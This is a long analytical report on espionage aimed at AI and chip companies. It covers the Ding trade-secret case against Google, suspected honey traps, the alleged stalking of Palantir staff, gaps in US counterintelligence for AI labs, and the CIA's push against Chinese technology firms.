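| Maximum per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

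Prosecutors who prove the foreign-government element of economic espionage don't have to show that anyone would profit or that the owner would suffer.

Before the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that prosecutors did not need to prove sponsorship or disclosure, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He added that the benefit to a government could be reputational, strategic or tactical. But he found it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government rather than to benefit himself from an opportunity it was providing.

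### The defence and the verdict

Much of Ding's defence at trial was that the documents were not trade secrets, because Google had not taken reasonable steps to protect them. His lawyers said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents he copied, and that Google's confidentiality labels were incoherent. They also said he had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them.

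The jury deliberated for about three hours on 29 January and found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. Jurors do not have to explain a verdict, so we don't know exactly why they rejected the defence, but they must have accepted that Google had adequately protected at least some documents in each category. Prosecutors had alleged that only employees who needed the seven categories of secrets for their work could open them. That could be true even if the defence was right about the 160,000 people, since most of the documents Ding copied were not among the 105 at issue.

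The argument that he never used the documents was weaker, because copying a trade secret with the required intent is already a crime. Prosecutors also had evidence of how he planned to profit. He had told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and prosecutors said the documents let him "skip huge parts of the design process".

### Why the espionage convictions fell

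The difficulty for prosecutors was that they had charged Ding with thefts between June 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence of a link to the Chinese government came from the last months of 2023. By then he was citing national AI policy in a presentation and applying to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai. He wrote in his application that his product would help China match international levels of computing power. A company memo from December described plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

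Prosecutors argued that Ding could have planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. At a hearing in May 2026, Judge Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intent that May from what he did in November 2022. Prosecutors also argued that Ding stole the secrets again in December 2023, when he downloaded them to his own computer. The judge doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen could be a new theft. In June he added that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

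Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts on 20 August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

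In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent. If Ding had written a plan to sell to Chinese state bodies before he copied the files, prosecutors would have had much of the evidence they lacked.

The ruling weakens the case as evidence of Chinese state espionage, because prosecutors proved only that an engineer stole documents to get ahead in business. The acquittal does not show that the Chinese government had no interest in the files, since proof beyond reasonable doubt is a high standard. China's talent programmes and AI subsidies may encourage such thefts without any official asking for them.

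### Sentence, appeal and sanctions

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He had faced up to ten years on each of the seven theft counts. The sentence may have been kept under a year because a noncitizen can face much harsher immigration consequences for a theft sentence of a year or more.

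The judge had rejected Ding's other challenges in June. He denied a retrial over the claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent (Law360, *USA v. Ding*), and two weeks later he upheld the theft convictions (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). By October Ding was appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

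Prosecutors could also appeal the acquittal, but it is unclear whether they have. They would have to persuade a higher court that a reasonable jury could have convicted him on the evidence, a standard that The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls demanding.

On 19 October the US government imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on MiraclePlus's management company and on three related entities. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The sanctions come under a 2023 law against significant theft of American trade secrets, so they did not depend on the espionage convictions. Officials, not a court, made the decision, and it does not prove that MiraclePlus knew Ding had stolen anything.

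### A stranger at the gym

There is no public evidence that a foreign official approached Ding. But an engineer in Google's AI division told the New York Times that a woman had approached him at an Equinox gym in New York earlier in 2026. She said she was from a small town in California, close to where he had grown up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something "felt off" and reported her to Google's security team, which later told him she was most likely a spy.

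A shared home region is an easy way to start a friendship, and a stranger can often find out where someone grew up from a school or an old social media post. The shared region could also have been a coincidence. A second person confirmed the engineer's account to the newspaper, but IANS's summary does not say how that person knew, why the security team suspected the woman, or which country she might have worked for. The incident is good evidence that Google takes such approaches seriously, but weaker evidence that a foreign service was behind this one.

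The engineer had apparently disclosed nothing when he reported her. Reporting someone is much easier for an employee who has just met a stranger than for an executive who is already in a relationship, as in the Nvidia affair.

### How common honey traps are

One unnamed member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey-trap cases had almost doubled in a year, according to a New York Times report relayed by IANS. The estimate has no starting number, so the rise could be from 5 cases to almost 10 or from 100 to almost 200, which would be far more worrying. It is also unclear how the team decides which incidents are suspicious enough to count.

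Better reporting could explain some or all of the increase. Suppose strangers made 100 suspicious approaches in each of two years, and employees reported 10 in the first year and 20 in the second. Reported incidents would double even though foreign services had changed nothing. Companies have recently been training staff to recognise honey traps, which should lead to more reports of both real and harmless approaches.

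In the defence industry, reports of suspicious contacts far outnumber confirmed incidents. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors with access to classified work, received more than 22,000 such reports in fiscal 2025, down from about 32,000 in the previous reporting period. But the number of incidents it attributed to foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology rose from more than 2,700 to about 2,900, or from about one for every 12 reports to one for every eight. The figures cover defence contractors and universities, so they cannot be used to estimate how often spies approach AI researchers.

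Google's count would be more useful if it included the number of reports, the number of employees, and the number of cases investigators confirmed. The company has reasons to keep these figures private, since a foreign service could use them to work out which approaches had gone unnoticed.

### What companies tell their staff

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all issued advice to staff in 2026. According to IANS, the advice ranged from avoiding strangers at industry events to not drinking alone in hotel bars. The summary does not specify which company gave which advice.

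Employees can easily avoid the hotel bar, but avoiding strangers at a conference is harder because meeting them is one of the main reasons to go. A researcher could follow a narrower rule, such as talking freely about published work and reporting anyone who keeps asking about unpublished work. This rule would also cover non-romantic approaches, including job offers like the one Ding received.

Some companies had also discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. This seems a poor idea, because married employees can have affairs too and may be easier to blackmail. The rule wouldn't cover approaches to women, and it would deny some men opportunities because of their sex and marital status, which California law generally prohibits. It also wouldn't have helped the Google engineer, who met the woman in New York.

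Employees are more likely to report an approach if they will not be punished for reporting it. Someone who has had a drink with a stranger against the company's advice may keep quiet for fear of getting into trouble. Security staff would then lose the reports they most need, so companies should make clear that employees who ignored the advice can still come forward safely.

### The man accused of following Palantir employees

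Federal prosecutors allege more threatening approaches to employees at Palantir. The authorities arrested Igor D'iu, the Russian accused of spying on the company's staff, on 30 October 2026. He has been in custody since his first court appearance on 2 November, according to Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent and stalking charges* (2026). A grand jury then indicted him on four charges: conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government, acting as one without notifying the attorney general, interstate stalking, and identity document fraud.

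The court papers describe a large defence technology company whose software Ukraine uses, but do not name Palantir. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports allegations that D'iu met his handlers through the messaging service Telegram and that they sent him profiles of particular employees, including their relatives, careers and home addresses. He allegedly posed as a food delivery driver and knocked on doors to check who lived there. It is unclear from the filings whether the laptop he allegedly placed near the company collected any data.

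The investigation began on about 3 September, when D'iu allegedly followed a female employee from Palantir's Palo Alto office and ran a red light as she tried to get away. She called the emergency number and found a police car. Officers traced him through the driving licence he had used to rent his car. The company then supplied footage of the car outside its office on earlier days, and possibly of two other attempts to follow staff.

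D'iu told police he had followed her because he wanted to ask her on a date, but prosecutors have evidence that points to a different reason. FBI agents say they found employee profiles, forged documents and $18,035 in cash at his home. He allegedly received three payments of $15,000 from couriers, who confirmed his identity by checking the serial number of a dollar bill he was holding against a photograph he had sent to his handlers. Investigators say he later told them that his handlers had said the work was for "the Motherland", and that they were targeting the company because it helped Ukraine.

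He pleaded not guilty to all charges in San Francisco on 24 November, according to *Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. His lawyers' arguments are not yet public. If jurors hear and believe his alleged statements, the date explanation will be hard to sustain. Prosecutors must still show that the people directing him worked for the Russian government, since anyone on Telegram can claim to.

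Roman Rozhavsky, an FBI counterintelligence official, said the Russian government had "recruited, directed, and funded" D'iu. In January he had said that Ding stole secrets on behalf of China's government, but the judge later found that prosecutors had not proved Ding acted for the government. Rozhavsky's statement about D'iu therefore deserves some caution, though the alleged payments and instructions are much more direct evidence of outside control than anything in Ding's case.

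The alleged purpose of the Palantir operation was also different. The US attorney described an effort to "target and harass" employees over their company's help to Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’* (2026). Constantin groups the case with the OpenAI recorder and the Nvidia affair as espionage against technology companies. Photographing laptop screens might yield technical secrets, but checking home addresses is more useful for frightening or hurting people. Employees targeted this way need protection at home and a number to call at any hour, which a company can offer without monitoring their work.

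## What the US government does to protect AI companies

The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the United States. It investigated the theft from Google and the alleged spying on OpenAI and Palantir, but in all three cases the company or an employee noticed something first. Google spotted an upload from China, OpenAI staff found a recorder, and a Palantir employee saw a car following her.

The FBI would have struggled to notice any of this itself. Agents need a company's consent or a legal order to search its computer logs. They usually need grounds for suspicion to get an order, and in Ding's case the evidence for suspecting him was in those logs.

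Much of an insider-risk team's work also falls outside the FBI's job. An engineer who sends a design file to the wrong address has probably not committed a crime, but his employer still wants the file back. Even when a crime is likely, such as when an employee is suspected of working for a foreign service, the FBI may prefer to leave him in place for months to find out who directs him, while his employer wants him away from its secrets at once. A former FBI officer on the company's staff could help arrange a compromise, such as moving the suspect to a less sensitive project without telling him why.

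### What agencies can tell a company

Any company can get general advice from the FBI, for example on how foreign intelligence services approach engineers. Warning a company about a particular employee is harder. If the information comes from an intercepted call or a source abroad, it will normally be classified, and officials may share it only with someone who holds a clearance and needs it for their work. The CIA could brief senior members of Congress about Alice Huang because their office gives them access to such intelligence, but serving on a company's board does not give someone that access.

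Only the government can give a company's staff security clearances, and it normally considers only people who need them for government work. Even a cleared investigator may be unable to use a classified warning, because she cannot repeat it to an uncleared chief executive or to the personnel department, who would have to approve a dismissal. Agencies can get around this by writing an unclassified version that leaves out how they got the information. This works well for a list of web addresses to block but badly for a warning about a person, because the company must then decide whether to act against an employee without knowing the reason for the suspicion.

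Officials have another reason to say little while an investigation is open. A company might confront the suspect too early, and court rules bar prosecutors and agents from revealing most of what a grand jury hears.

*Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives say this help is often one-sided. Both could be right. A company that hands over a month of network records and hears nothing back may have helped agents identify an intruder, but it has no way of knowing this and has learned nothing about protecting itself. The executives' complaint would be most serious if agencies were withholding information they could lawfully share. For example, telling a company whether its report was useful would take very little effort and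 would often reveal no secrets.

### Why an AI laboratory falls outside the contractor rules

The government has much more control over security at cleared defence contractors, the companies it has approved to handle classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, oversees most of them.

| | Cleared defence contractor | AI company without classified work |
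|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The government investigates employees who need classified information | The company does its own checks |
| Foreign nationals | They normally cannot hold a clearance | They can do most jobs, subject to export controls |
| Suspicious contacts | The company must report them | The company may report them |
| Insider-risk programme | The government requires one, run by a named senior official | The company decides |
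| Foreign ownership | The government can insist on limits to the owner's control | The government can review some investments |

An AI company comes under these rules only if a government agency or an existing cleared contractor sponsors it for work that involves classified information. The rules protect the government's secrets, and officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The weights of a commercial model normally belong to the company that trained it, so a spy could steal weights of great military value without taking any classified information.

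The AI companies' defence contracts only partly change this. If OpenAI or Anthropic does classified work for the Pentagon, the rules apply to the people and places involved. They may not cover a researcher in the same building who is training the next commercial model.

Extending the rules to whole companies would mean that AI companies' many foreign researchers lose access to their own work or have to leave, and a clearance can take months. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, proposes something looser. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his written testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, he argues that a company can become a target for foreign spies within months, when a prototype suddenly works. He calls this crossing a "counterintelligence threshold" and says that the government has no systematic way to notice it, and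 that officials too often learn what is at stake only after the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in.

Under his plan, the government would offer such companies a named counterintelligence contact, threat intelligence and voluntary security assessments. The companies would have stronger duties only if they received classified information or sensitive contracts. He wants a more demanding arrangement for the leading AI developers. The government would share classified warnings and help with vetting, and in return the companies would meet serious standards for monitoring, access and suppliers' security.

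Feith's concern about identifying which companies are targets applies mainly to small startups, since intelligence services already know about large companies such as OpenAI. Officials know they need to protect the large AI companies but have few powers to require good security. A voluntary bargain might not change much at a company that thinks its security is already good enough.

### The July hearing

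Former officials had made a broader complaint to the same committee on 21 July 2026. The hearing was part of a yearlong review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). The review covered how threats to the country had changed since the 2001 attacks and whether the intelligence agencies were equipped to counter those of the next 25 years. Spying on AI companies was one of many subjects, along with drones, cyberattacks and foreign influence campaigns.

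Frank Cilluffo, who advised President George W. Bush on homeland security, told the committee that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build the most advanced models. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the agencies were behind because counterterrorism after 2001 drew resources away from tracking China's attempts to place spies in American companies.

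Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the government is less able to understand or shape AI because private companies lead its development (IANS, 2026). This also makes counterintelligence harder, because an agent who doesn't know which training methods are valuable will struggle to judge who would want them or how much damage a leak has done.

Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the committee that many states are poorly equipped to track Chinese spying. In his written testimony, *25 Years After 9/11*, he proposes giving more work on foreign governments to fusion centres, where state and local police share information about threats with federal agencies, and placing civilian intelligence staff there to make up for a shortage of officers. HSToday's *House Intelligence Committee Examines State Role in Counterintelligence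 Efforts* describes a separate hearing on the states' role that the committee had held six days earlier. Jones's testimony is not specifically about AI companies, but the Palantir case supports his point, because it began with a frightened driver and a local police car, and a less thorough department might have treated it as an ordinary stalking complaint.

Jones also warned about the lapse of Section 702, a law that lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The law had expired on 12 June after Congress failed to extend it, though existing court approvals might let collection continue for a while. An intercepted message between a foreign officer and his superiors may be the only early sign that they have targeted a particular engineer, so losing these intercepts could leave the FBI with fewer warnings to pass on.

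The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, called for closer partnerships with companies and fewer barriers between intelligence and law enforcement. He also said the country should not copy the surveillance systems of authoritarian states. These aims conflict in practice because the easiest way for an agency to protect a laboratory would be to collect a lot of information about the people who work there.

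DiMolfetta noted that, at the time of the hearing, the White House had told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not set up a counterintelligence framework for it similar to the one for quantum computing. Recent executive orders had assigned the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from spies. Without a similar framework for AI, a company may have to deal with the FBI, military investigators and the Commerce Department separately, and none of them is clearly responsible if a warning doesn't reach the right people.

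### The strike force and its end

The Biden administration had tried to bring some of these agencies together. In early 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to keep advanced American technology from hostile governments. Its local teams combined prosecutors, FBI agents and Commerce's export investigators. One case can involve both a stolen design and an illegal shipment, and each department holds part of the evidence. Commerce has records of who applied for export licences, for instance, while the FBI can investigate a buyer's ties to a foreign intelligence service. The Justice Department credited the strike force with coordinating the first charges against Ding in March 2024.

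By the end of 2024 the strike force had brought 25 criminal cases, or about one a month, according to IANS's summary of the New York Times report. IANS calls this a 50% increase but does not say what the increase is measured against. Many of the cases concerned electronics or aircraft parts bound for Russia or Iran, so the total is weak evidence of how well the strike force protected AI companies.

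The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to six people cited by the Times. Six sources are good evidence, and the White House did not contradict them in the reply that IANS quotes. An official said the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology.

Prosecutions have continued without the strike force. In autumn 2026 the Justice Department charged Alfozan and D'iu and took over the Megaspeed investigation from Commerce, so the two departments can still work together. The strike force's absence may matter most in less prominent cases. A prosecutor who handles one export case every few years has to learn the law and find the right Commerce investigator each time, and may decide that a small case isn't worth the effort. Comparing the number of similar cases in 2025 and 2026 with the earlier 25 cases would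 help show whether this has happened.

The wider evidence on the government's effort is mixed. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argued that shifts in priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had weakened the government's ability to detect and stop Chinese theft. But in July 2026 the FBI announced 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53% rise in counterintelligence arrests, according to Legis1 (2026). The increase suggests that the FBI has not abandoned counterintelligence, but it doesn't show that AI companies are safer. The arrests could involve military secrets or the harassment of exiles, and an arrest often comes long after the theft.

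### What the administration points to

Two of the administration's measures deal directly with advanced AI. The first is NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that President Trump issued on 5 June 2026. It directs agencies to partner with willing AI companies to protect their technology, including by helping them vet personnel.

The help with vetting could be valuable because the government has information that no background-check company can buy. Immigration records might show that an applicant has used another name, and intelligence files might link a former employer to a foreign service. Private employers normally cannot ask the FBI to check an applicant against its files unless a law allows it for their industry, as it does for nuclear power plants. A memorandum cannot change such laws, and the value of the help depends heavily on whether agencies check names or only advise companies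 on what to look for. If agencies check names, a company could reject a good applicant because of an error in a file that neither the company nor the applicant is allowed to see.

The word "willing" also limits the memorandum, which instructs agencies rather than companies. A company with poor security can decline the offer. The companies most likely to accept are probably those that already take spying seriously. Some companies may hesitate because a partnership could expose their mistakes to agencies that also investigate them, or because their staff and customers distrust the intelligence services.

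The second measure is the Super Intelligence Task Force, which the Justice Department announced on 5 November and which is meant to guard against the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states, criminal groups and others. Misuse is different from theft, such as an engineer copying training methods for a competitor. A criminal who pays for a chatbot and uses it to write malware has misused the model without stealing anything from its developer. A foreign state would do both if it stole a model's weights and then used the model for hacking.

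Neither measure fully replaces the strike force. NSPM-11 does not recreate the local teams of prosecutors and export investigators, and the new task force has a different purpose. But NSPM-11 is meant to prevent thefts, which prosecutors usually cannot do, so it may help AI companies more than another 25 cases would have. The simplest early sign of whether it is working would be the number of companies that have accepted help under it, but that number is unclear.

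### The defence agency's figures

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency publishes some of the few regular figures on foreign attempts to get American technology. In fiscal 2025, the incidents it identified rose roughly 7%, to about 2,900, while reports of suspicious contacts fell about 30%, to more than 22,000.

The two numbers measure different things. If an unknown foreign firm emails an engineer at a radar company to ask for a component's specifications, for example, the engineer tells the security office, which sends the agency a report. The agency's analysts then try to work out who was behind the email. They count an incident if they conclude that a foreign entity was seeking sensitive technology, but not if the sender was an ordinary customer.

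Reports can fall sharply without any change in spying. One fraudulent email sent to 500 contractors could produce 500 reports, so a year with fewer mass mailings would produce thousands fewer reports. Contractors may also have started filtering out more junk or missing more suspicious contacts. With fewer reports to read, analysts may have had time to examine each one more carefully, which alone could explain a 7% rise in incidents. But if contractors had stopped reporting many real approaches, the true number of attempts could have risen by far more than 7%.

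The figures are even less informative about AI companies, because a company without classified work does not have to report to the agency. Palantir, a defence contractor, would have to report suspicious contacts, but Google would not normally have to report a stranger who approached an AI engineer at a gym, unless the engineer held a clearance. If more AI companies take on classified work, the agency will receive more reports from them even if spies are no more active.

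The dates don't fit either, because fiscal 2025 ended in September 2025, before the gym approach, the alleged bugging at OpenAI and the alleged pursuit of Palantir's staff. The agency's next report will cover only part of that period, and most of those events will still be outside its scope.

The partnerships under NSPM-11 could produce better figures. AI companies could use the same definition to report suspicious approaches to one agency, which could publish a yearly industry total and the number of employees covered. A foreign service would learn little from the total about which of its approaches had gone unnoticed.

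## The CIA's recruitment drive against Chinese AI and chip companies

US agencies also spy on companies abroad. On 8 September 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said that the agency was taking on its largest class of operations staff in 20 years. He also said it needed different targets, because private companies now hold much of the information it wants. He did not say that the CIA was hiring these staff to spy on Chinese AI and chip companies.

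### The largest class in 20 years

Ellis was speaking at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in Washington. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that he said the Directorate of Operations, which runs the CIA's human spying, had taken on its largest class in two decades, and that the agency was meeting every hiring target for the fiscal year. MeriTalk paraphrases him and gives no figures. The fiscal year runs from October to September, so he was presumably comparing 2026 with the years since about 2006.

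The CIA has kept the size of a record class secret before. In the early 2000s it announced the largest class of new officers in its history, CBS News' *A Bumper Crop Of Spies* reported. Officials said the class numbered in the scores and that a more exact figure would reveal too much to other countries. That class probably falls outside the 20-year period Ellis cited, so the 2026 class could well be smaller than it.

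His comparison also seems to cover more than operations officers. The directorate employs data specialists, linguists and programme managers too, and it is unclear how many of the new class will ever recruit a source.

A large class also doesn't necessarily mean a larger CIA. Intelligence Online's *Le renseignement demande à ses futurs employés des gages de loyauté* (2026) reported in May that hiring across the US intelligence agencies was speeding up after a year of hiring freezes and staff cuts, so some of the new officers may be filling gaps. Ellis said he wanted "a minimal workforce" in five years, with more technical training than today's.

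Ellis said the CIA needed different expertise and targets because of competition with China. But in MeriTalk's account, he did not say the new class would work on Chinese companies, and the directorate also works on terrorism, weapons proliferation and other countries. Some of the new officers will probably work on Chinese technology, but there is no public figure for how many.

### From finding a source to handling one

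Recruiting a spy begins with a gap in what the government knows. Collection management officers decide which questions need answers, and targeters search large sets of data for people who could answer them. An operations officer then arranges to meet one of these people and judges what the person knows, what might persuade them to help and whether they could be working for the other side. If the person seems suitable, the officer builds a relationship with them and eventually asks them to spy.

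Handling begins once he agrees. The officer arranges secret meetings, questions the source and keeps checking that the information is worth the danger to him. In a CIA podcast, the head of the directorate at the time described meeting "a terrified human being" in a dark car and having to reassure him. He also said the agency does not blackmail people and that sources come forward because of their beliefs. The podcast is partly a recruitment tool, so it gives a flattering account. The CIA also pays sources, and a grudge against an employer can motivate them as much as a belief.

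A company engineer may know things that satellites can't detect. If US officials want to know whether export controls are slowing a Chinese chipmaker, they can buy its best processor and test it, but they won't learn from this how many of the chips on each silicon wafer work. An engineer at the factory knows that figure. If it is low, the engineer also knows whether the cause is the lack of a foreign machine, which suggests that the controls are working, or a mistake that the company will fix by spring, which suggests that they will soon matter less.

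An engineer can also help hackers get into a company's systems. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that some of the CIA's hacking requires recruiting a source or sending an officer somewhere dangerous to gain access. An AI developer's most sensitive servers may have no connection to the internet, so someone who can enter the building could be more useful than clever malware.

Engineers attend conferences abroad, which makes them easier to meet than senior officials, but running a source who lives in China is very hard. The authorities can track people through cameras and phones, and Chinese law allows the death penalty for serious espionage. Paul Kolbe, a former CIA officer, told Michigan Public (2021) that the agency "can't flip a switch" and have sources there, because officers must first learn the language and culture and earn people's trust. All the directorate's officers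 start at entry level, according to a case officer advertisement on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site. The class of 2026 is therefore unlikely to be running sources inside Chinese AI companies for several years.

The CIA has also had to rebuild its network in China. It lost a string of sources there during a two-year Chinese counterintelligence campaign that began in 2010, according to a CNN story carried by the local broadcaster KQ2. In May 2025 a senior intelligence official told reporters that human intelligence collection against China "has greatly improved" (Stars and Stripes, 2025). But the same article describes CIA director John Ratcliffe as alarmed by the state of the agency's human spying in general, and outsiders cannot check either assessment.

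### Ellis's remarks and the Chinese reply

Ellis argued that because the competition with China is economic, information held by Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology can also count as intelligence. This wording comes from China Military's *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a hostile commentary first published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Ma (2026) gives a similar account in *The Pentagon is reportedly ramping up economic warfare and espionage*, citing the New York Times. According to the commentary, the Times called the remarks "rare", because US officials have traditionally said little in public about such spying.

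The policy predated the openness about it. In January 2025, Ratcliffe (2025) told senators that technology was "both a tool and a target" for the CIA. That May, in *Remarks from CIA Deputy Director Michael J. Ellis*, Ellis (2025) listed China and emerging technologies first among the agency's priorities.

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 11 September by expressing "grave concerns" and accusing the United States of "bandit logic", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). It also threatened to punish offenders under China's Counter-Espionage Law. The dispute came shortly before a planned meeting between the two countries' leaders, according to CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026).

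The Global Times commentary argued that the CIA was exaggerating the Chinese threat to prove it was still needed. The argument has some merit, since an agency with more targets can ask for more money, but the same is true of China's Ministry of State Security. The commentary also repeated the ministry's claim to have dealt the CIA's networks in China a "fatal blow". The losses after 2010 make this believable for the early 2010s, but it conflicts with what US officials say about the present. Each side has an obvious reason to sound confident.

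The Commerce Ministry was more specific in the full Chinese text of its reply, accusing the United States of ignoring its own written rules against stealing trade secrets to help American companies.

### Spying for the government and spying for companies

It first cited Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), which President Obama issued in January 2014. PPD-28 allowed agencies to collect foreign companies' trade secrets only to protect the national security of the United States or its allies and partners. It prohibited collecting them to give American companies a competitive advantage. A 2022 executive order repeated both points.

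If the CIA learned how a Chinese factory gets more working chips from each wafer, under this policy it could tell the officials who decide which machines to restrict, but it could not steal the method for Intel. Ellis's reported remarks do not break the rule, because he did not say that the CIA would pass secrets to American companies. To show a violation, the Commerce Ministry would need evidence that the CIA does so.

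However, both documents deal with signals intelligence (intercepted communications and data) and do not directly cover an engineer who hands papers to an operations officer. For human sources, the limit rests mainly on a policy much older than PPD-28. *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), an essay on ChinaTechNews.com, traces the policy's history. In the early 1970s the Nixon administration considered giving intelligence to American carmakers, but the president's advisory board rejected the idea as "inappropriate". In the early 1990s a case officer told the CIA's director that he would give his life for his country, "but not for a company".

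The United States and China reached a similar understanding in September 2015, when Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give companies a commercial advantage. The understanding also left out human sources and had no means of enforcement. The Ministry of State Security then took over more of China's espionage, and the Justice Department later accused hackers linked to the ministry of trying to steal American technology, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Woman Who Targeted Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Was Recruited* (2026). The ministry's alleged chip campaign, which Deccan Chronicle described, would breach the understanding's principle if the campaign helps Chinese companies acquire chips for commercial use.

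American spying on foreign companies is well documented. The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported in 2014 that papers leaked by Edward Snowden indicated the NSA had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. The agency wanted to learn about Huawei's links to the Chinese army and to use its equipment to spy on other countries. The papers did not show the NSA giving Huawei's designs to an American competitor, so the case fits the US distinction between spying for government purposes and spying to help companies.

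An older case is harder to classify. The Baltimore Sun reported in 1995 that the NSA had intercepted calls and faxes showing that agents for Airbus, the European aircraft maker, were offering bribes to a Saudi official. The agency told US officials who were backing the American bid, and Boeing and McDonnell Douglas won the $6 billion order. Exposing bribery is a legitimate aim for a government, but it also greatly benefited American companies. Similarly, intelligence that leads officials to impose export controls on a Chinese chipmaker also helps its American competitors.

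AI weakens the distinction further. A Chinese developer can sell the same model to shoppers and to the army, so an American agency could justify spying on almost any leading AI company on national security grounds. China could say the same about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have defence contracts. US law would not accept that justification, because stealing their secrets for a foreign government is economic espionage even if that government wants them only for its army. The ministry's complaint of double standards is strongest here, because the United States treats as a serious crime what it allows its own agencies to do for security reasons.

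Some Americans want to drop the distinction. *The Case for Economic Espionage* argues that agencies should be free to pass foreign commercial secrets to American companies working on important technologies. Its main reason is that private companies now make many of the breakthroughs on which national security depends, while China is catching up or already ahead in many fields. It also cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, which counted 224 Chinese-sponsored espionage incidents against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology.

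The essay accepts that this would need strict rules to protect competition and prevent political favouritism. Choosing who receives the secrets would be difficult. If the CIA obtained a better training method from a Chinese laboratory, giving it only to OpenAI would harm Anthropic and Google, while giving it to all three would make a leak more likely and endanger the source. A company that used the method might also face lawsuits abroad. The United States would also find it harder to object to Chinese theft, which would be a serious drawback while American companies still have the best AI models.

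The CIA is getting closer to technology companies even without a change in policy. In June, Ratcliffe said the agency had set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships and made nearly 400 technology purchases in six months (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). There is no public evidence that the CIA has given Chinese secrets to the companies it buys from, but officials who know what a Chinese competitor is building may find it hard to keep that knowledge out of discussions about what they want to buy.

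### The Pentagon's reported plans

The Pentagon may also be expanding its spying on foreign industry. In October the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon was planning a network of officers who would pose as businesspeople and hide their links to the government. Six people familiar with the plan told the Post that the programme was not yet operating, according to Xinhua's *Pentagon eyes deep-cover spy network targeting rivals* (2026). Such officers cannot work from an embassy or claim diplomatic immunity if arrested, and the plan could overlap with the CIA's work.

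Politico then reported that the Defense Department was building up a Technology Support Office to sabotage foreign technology programmes. According to Ma's account of the report, the department created the office in April from two secret programmes that had carried out sabotage on a smaller scale since 2023. Unlike espionage, sabotage aims to make a foreign project fail and need not give anyone in the United States new knowledge.

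The Pentagon told both outlets that their information was "simply not true". Accounts from six sources are reasonable evidence that officials discussed a deep-cover network, but not that it will ever operate. The reports could still cause trouble for genuine American executives in China, because the authorities there now have another reason to suspect them of spying.

### Whether the CIA and AI companies compete for staff

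The CIA and the AI companies mostly want people at different stages of their careers. The agency trains beginners, including some with less than three years of professional experience, while OpenAI wants a senior investigator with eight years in investigations. The companies are more likely to take officers the CIA has already trained than to compete for its new recruits.

The CIA competes with the companies' engineering departments for technical recruits. Ellis wants more people with scientific and technical training, and Ratcliffe says more officers will have to be as comfortable with code as with human sources. A graduate qualified for either job would almost certainly earn more at an AI company. Even in counterintelligence, the companies' pay usually starts at about the top of the general federal pay scale.

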